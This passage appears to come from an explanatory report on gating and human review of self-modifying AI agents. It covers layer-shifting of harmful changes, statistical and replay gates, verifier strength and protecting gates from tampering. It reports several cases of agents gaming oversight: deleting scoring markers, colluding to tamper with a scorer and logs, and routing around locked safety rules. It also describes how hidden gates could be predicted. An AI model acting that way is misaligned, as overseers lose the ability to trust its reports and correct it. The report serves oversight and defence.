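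If an overseer catches a larger share of the harmful changes in one layer than in another, the second layer's share of the remaining problems rises even if the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose the agent makes ten harmful changes a month to its instructions and ten to its memory, and the overseer catches nine of the changes to instructions and one of the changes to memory. One harmful instruction and nine harmful notes remain, so 90% of the remaining problems are in memory. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that reviewing the instructions causes additional harmful changes elsewhere.

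*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) similarly argues that developers who monitor models' written reasoning and fix only the problems the monitor finds will favour problems it misses. Composer's needless questions show that training can push a model towards behaviour that the reward does not penalise. In that case the model's behaviour changed, but the habit did not move from one layer to another.

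The closest experimental evidence comes from a simple game. In *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, Liu and Xia (2026) had two learning agents exchange messages by either of two routes. They found that penalties on a closely watched route pushed most messages onto the other, even though it was less reliable and cost more to use. When the researchers watched both routes equally, most of the shift disappeared, but the agents kept communicating. These agents were not rewriting their prompts or memories, so the result supports the hypothesis only by analogy.

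The game does suggest that changes are most likely to shift to the layer that is easiest to change. Its agents changed routes because avoiding the penalties outweighed the drawbacks of the new route. The refund agent can write a note with little effort, but changing its weights takes a training run that it may be unable to start. Strict review of its instructions would therefore be more likely to push changes into memory than into weights, unless the company already trains the model on the agent's conversations.

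A direct test would give copies of one agent the same tasks and rewards. Reviewers would check only the instructions of some copies, all layers of others, and nothing in the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the copies with only their instructions reviewed should make more harmful changes to memory than the copies with no reviews. Until someone runs such a test on self-modifying agents, an overseer can also track a result that would change no matter which layer holds the lesson, such as the share of customers who receive refunds they never requested.

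## Deciding which changes may persist

A gate is a test outside the agent that a proposed change must pass before it persists. If the refund agent writes ten new rules a week, the shop's gate determines which of them stay in force. The strictest gate anyone has described requires a mathematical proof that the change helps.

### Proof of benefit

The Gödel Machine works on its task while part of it searches for proofs, as Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Its code includes axioms about the hardware, the program itself, the environments it might meet, and its utility, meaning the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher produces possible rewrites and runs one only after proving a theorem of this form:

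u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Here u is the utility minus a penalty for computation. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that merely beats the present program doesn't qualify. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that qualifies is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The proof also covers the effects on all later rewrites, so the machine can replace even its own proof searcher.

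The machine doesn't have to calculate u exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, a short proof may be enough. But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and someone has to supply the axioms. For the refund agent, the axioms would have to describe how a language model responds to a new instruction and how customers respond to the model, and nobody knows how to write such axioms. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark tests instead of proofs in the Darwin Gödel Machine for a similar reason. Even a new tool that seems certain to help a coding agent may confuse it, depending on the model and the task.

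### What a test can promise

A test gives evidence from a sample, and a useless change can pass by luck. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of useless changes, an agent that proposes 20 of them will get one through on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by setting an error budget δ for the agent's whole life. The k-th test may use only

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

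as its chance of a false acceptance. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests the agent takes. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't raise the measured score is at most 5%.

The error budget makes real improvements harder to accept. In one calculation, a test limited to 512 samples accepted a modest improvement 29% of the time at a significance level of 0.05, but only 5% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. In another experiment, a program adjusted its own settings on numerical problems. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but they needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each change did just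 as well in this experiment with fewer comparisons.

Even with an error budget, a test guarantees much less than a proof because it covers only one score on one kind of task. It doesn't limit the risk of rare disasters, show that waiting would have been worse, or cover how a change affects later ones.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if agents may run any program for any length of time. They construct an agent that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that requires proofs avoids false acceptances but misses infinitely many real improvements.

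A time limit on each test removes this paradox, because the agent can't finish running the gate before time is up. But the gate then measures only what happens within the limit. Suppose an agent can solve all ten test cases, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes it solve one more case quickly and fail another completely. The gate accepts every update because the score rises each time. After five updates, the score has risen from zero to five, but the number of cases the agent can solve has fallen from ten to five. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit.

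### Replaying failures and successes

The gate that Tayebati and colleagues built in 2026 checks whether a new rule damages anything that already worked. It is part of a four-step process:

1. **Detect.** After each turn, a program scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It raises an alert if the agent makes no real progress for ten turns while its best score is below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. A further check looks for a concrete error, such as a wrong tool call, and saves confirmed failures as test cases.
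2. **Propose.** The agent writes a rule to prevent the failure.
3. **Replay.** The system reruns up to three similar failures with the rule in force. It also reruns up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions where the agent did well on at least one measure.
4. **Admit or reject.** The rule stays if the score it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one of the failures, and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

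The gate rejects a change that lowers any score, even if it raises another by more. Suppose the refund agent writes itself the rule "pay as soon as you find the order". On replay, the agent's score for completing tasks rises by 0.30 in a case that had stalled, but the gate rejects the rule because the score for correct tool use falls by 0.10 in an old case that needed a fraud check.

When replay is impossible, the rule stays in force for three more sessions, and the gate keeps it if the original failure stops or happens sufficiently less often. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage the rule causes elsewhere.

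The researchers ran four models on four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate admitted 1,244. It rejected 383 of the others because of how they performed in replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked, and the other 172 had brought no improvement. A gate that checked only the original failure would have admitted all 211.

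The true number of damaging rules could be higher or lower than 211. Two protected cases are a small sample, so the gate probably missed some damage. But agents also vary from run to run, and the gate compares several scores on up to five cases. Chance alone will sometimes lower a score by 0.05, so some of the 211 rules may have been harmless. The researchers didn't repeat the replays to check.

The gate also used replay to decide on only about 800 of the 2,306 rules, and used forward trials for the rest. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that the system couldn't replay, the gate admitted all 70 rules.

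In all 16 comparisons, the same agents had higher average task scores with the system than without it, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In the largest comparison, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. These results don't show how much the gate itself contributed, because the researchers didn't test agents that kept every rule they wrote. The system also raised the total cost by 72% and made tasks take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

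Rules that had each passed the gate also seem to have done harm together. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, began a series of tasks 0.017 points ahead of the version without the system and ended 0.016 points behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The system's retest of the whole rule set checks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single saved case, so it can miss a small decline across many tasks.

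Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't adversarial. Their gate doesn't protect against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores a rejected behaviour somewhere else. Even an agent without bad intent can do the second, by saving a rejected rule as a note that no gate checks.

### Safeguards that seem to do nothing

Replay can show that a change is harmless today without showing that it will stay harmless. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent whose notes held several users' login details. Four overlapping safeguards in its instructions were meant to stop it from using the wrong person's login. In most of their experiments, a program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, and a gate compared the agent before and after each deletion.

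As long as one working safeguard remained, deleting another had almost no visible effect. In one run, the gate checked for harm in every relevant test and still accepted three such deletions. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% after the researchers switched it to the weaker Qwen3-30B. A shop could likewise fail to notice missing safeguards until it moved its refund agent to a cheaper model.

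Stricter statistical tests help preserve safeguards that don't reduce an agent's performance. A gate that accepted any higher score left five of six agents unprotected, while one that required a significant improvement left none unprotected. But when a safeguard does reduce performance, a more sensitive test is more likely to favour removing it. In a second environment, where agents cleaned up a simulated computer system, a safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. All six agents stayed protected when the gates used 20 test tasks, but all six ended up unprotected when the gates used 40.

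So and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to lock the safety instructions so the agent can't edit them, but one agent then added advice against "extra profile/account checks" in an unlocked part. The second was to test each new version by removing each remaining safeguard in turn, and to accept the version only if it stays safe every time. The second remedy kept all six agents protected in the login tests. For the refund agent, the shop would switch off the photo check and see whether the fraud check still stopped bad claims, then do the reverse.

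### How far to trust the verifier

Every gate relies on a verifier, the program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Wang and Qi measure a verifier's strength, σ, by comparing its verdicts with those of a trusted reference. On the airline benchmark, the reference mainly checks whether the reservations database ended up correct. They had a language model judge the same 80 attempts:

| | Reference: success | Reference: failure |
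|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 30 | 4 |
| Judge: failure | 8 | 38 |

Strength is the Matthews correlation between the two sets of verdicts. If a and d are the numbers of agreed successes and failures, b is the number of false approvals and c the number of false rejections, then

σ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For this judge, σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 1,108 / 1,580 = 0.70. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict counts as 0, even though its simple accuracy can be high. If an agent succeeds in 76 of 80 attempts, a verifier that approves everything is right 95% of the time but detects none of the four failures.

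The 0.70 is uncertain because all four false approvals came from one task and the eight false rejections from two, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.00. False approvals matter more than false rejections because only false approvals let bad changes through. Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier wrongly approves fewer than 5% of failures would take about 59 separate failed tasks with no false approvals, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05.

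Wang and Qi also found that a gate on their own platform was not applying half of its instructions. Before the platform trains a model, a language model judge scores the training data for variety. It should reward data drawn from many tasks and penalise data dominated by one. In its normal setting, the judge scored the data 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied 33% of the examples or 83%. Nine of the 37 configurations gave the same score at every level of imbalance. None produced an error message, so the gate had seemed to work.

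The researchers exposed the problem by deleting all information about imbalance from the judge's input. The score stayed at 0.250, so the judge couldn't have been using that information. This test takes only a few dozen model calls, and an overseer should repeat it whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. All nine faulty configurations used the smallest of three judges, and the two larger ones responded to imbalance when given the same data. An exact instruction also helped the small judge: when the prompt set a maximum score of 0.10 for data with more than half its examples from one task, it complied in all 30 matched runs. With the original wording, it never scored such data that low.

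### A rule for unattended changes

Wang and Qi's rule allows unattended changes only when the old version has been saved (g = 0) and the verifier is reliable. A verifier counts as reliable only if someone has measured its strength and found it above a chosen minimum.

If either condition fails or nobody has checked it, the platform leaves the decision to a person. Both conditions are necessary because even a strong verifier makes rare mistakes, which would be hard to reverse without a saved copy. If the verifier is weak, the agent would keep adopting bad changes and undoing them, even with a saved copy.

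The table applies the rule to each layer. Wang and Qi don't classify notes or scaffold code, so those two rows extend their rule based on evidence from earlier sections.

| Change | Can the platform restore the old version? | Can it trust the verifier? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, from saved text | If someone has measured it | May run unattended |
| Tool definitions and skills | Yes, from saved files | If someone has measured it | May run unattended |
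| Weights | Yes, from the previous adapter | No, because it is a learned judge that can fail silently | A person approves |
| Notes | Only with saved versions and a record of what the agent derived from each note | Rarely, because a note's effect depends on what the agent retrieves with it | A person approves shared notes |
| Scaffold code | Only if the undo has passed its own tests | For task success, but less so for safety | A person approves changes to permissions, logs or tests |

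Wang and Qi did not separately test their verdicts on tools, skills and weights, which follow from their definitions. The verdict on skills looks too generous for a skill that other agents can copy, since restoring one file would leave the copies unchanged.

They also can't say how strong a verifier has to be. In their simulations, the loss from choosing worse changes began to grow when strength fell below a threshold between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged. The loss reached 6.7 percentage points for a verifier with no strength, but they used only 20 test tasks, so it could have been due to chance. They estimate that confirming it would take about 220 tasks.

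The rule also does not cover the effects a change has before someone reverses it, so the shop should also limit the agent's actions, for example by capping payments during the first week after any change.

### Keeping the gate out of reach

A gate works only if the agent can influence its decisions solely by making better proposals. The Gödel machine could rewrite its own proof searcher because it first had to prove that doing so was worthwhile. Passing a test doesn't prove that a change is worthwhile, so Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of past tests in a protected layer that the agent can't edit. Any change to that layer needs a separate justification beyond passing the old test. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that follows the same principle and also rejects ties and refuses any change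 when the only available tests are out of date.

The evidence needs the same protection as the gate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program looked for, without changing the program itself. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation worked together on ways to tamper with their automated scorer and the records of their actions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

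If the agent can erase the record of its failed attempts, it can submit the same useless rule until the rule passes. A rule with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. If the agent can overwrite the saved versions, the copy the overseer was relying on may already contain the bad change. The shop should therefore store the record of attempts and the saved versions under an account that the agent can't write to. It should also check that the version it installs is exactly the one it tested, as Wu and colleagues did by comparing digital fingerprints of the model's weights.

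Keeping the gate's code secret is weaker protection. Moser and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to predict a hidden gate from its decisions. If the refund agent sees hundreds of verdicts, it may learn which phrases make the judge more likely to approve a proposal. Using fresh test cases and telling the agent less about why a proposal failed both make this harder.

### When human approval adds information

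A person can know things that no test contains. The shop's manager may know that a supplier has recalled a kettle, or that the shop never meant the agent to give goodwill refunds. The manager can also notice that nobody has written a test for some kind of harm. Moser and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, though the person may still be wrong.

Reading a proposed change is often not enough to judge it. The active rules in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment averaged 348 characters and take less than a minute to read, but the text alone wouldn't show which old cases a rule would make worse. A reviewer can judge a rule much better with the replay results, including the conversations that went differently under it.

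At ten minutes each, reviewing all 2,306 proposed rules would take 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. The system also sent 268 notices marked as needing a person, alongside about 10,500 others. Reviewing only those 268 would take about 45 hours, but the reviewer would then depend on the system to identify which notices need a person.

When reviewers have too many changes to examine, they can end up approving them without proper scrutiny. The shop can test for this as it would test an automatic verifier, by mixing known harmful changes into the queue. A reviewer who approves 95 of 100 good changes and 90 of 100 harmful ones has a strength of only 0.09. Requiring that reviewer's approval in addition to an automatic gate would slow the process and make it hardly any safer.

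Reviewers' time is better spent on changes that the automatic gate can't assess, such as weight updates, the removal of safeguards and edits to the gate itself. Wang and Qi's platform helps by recording why it refused each change. If no copy of the old version exists, the reviewer can have someone save one before the change goes live. If nobody has measured the verifier, measuring it once may let the gate decide many later cases without a person's approval.
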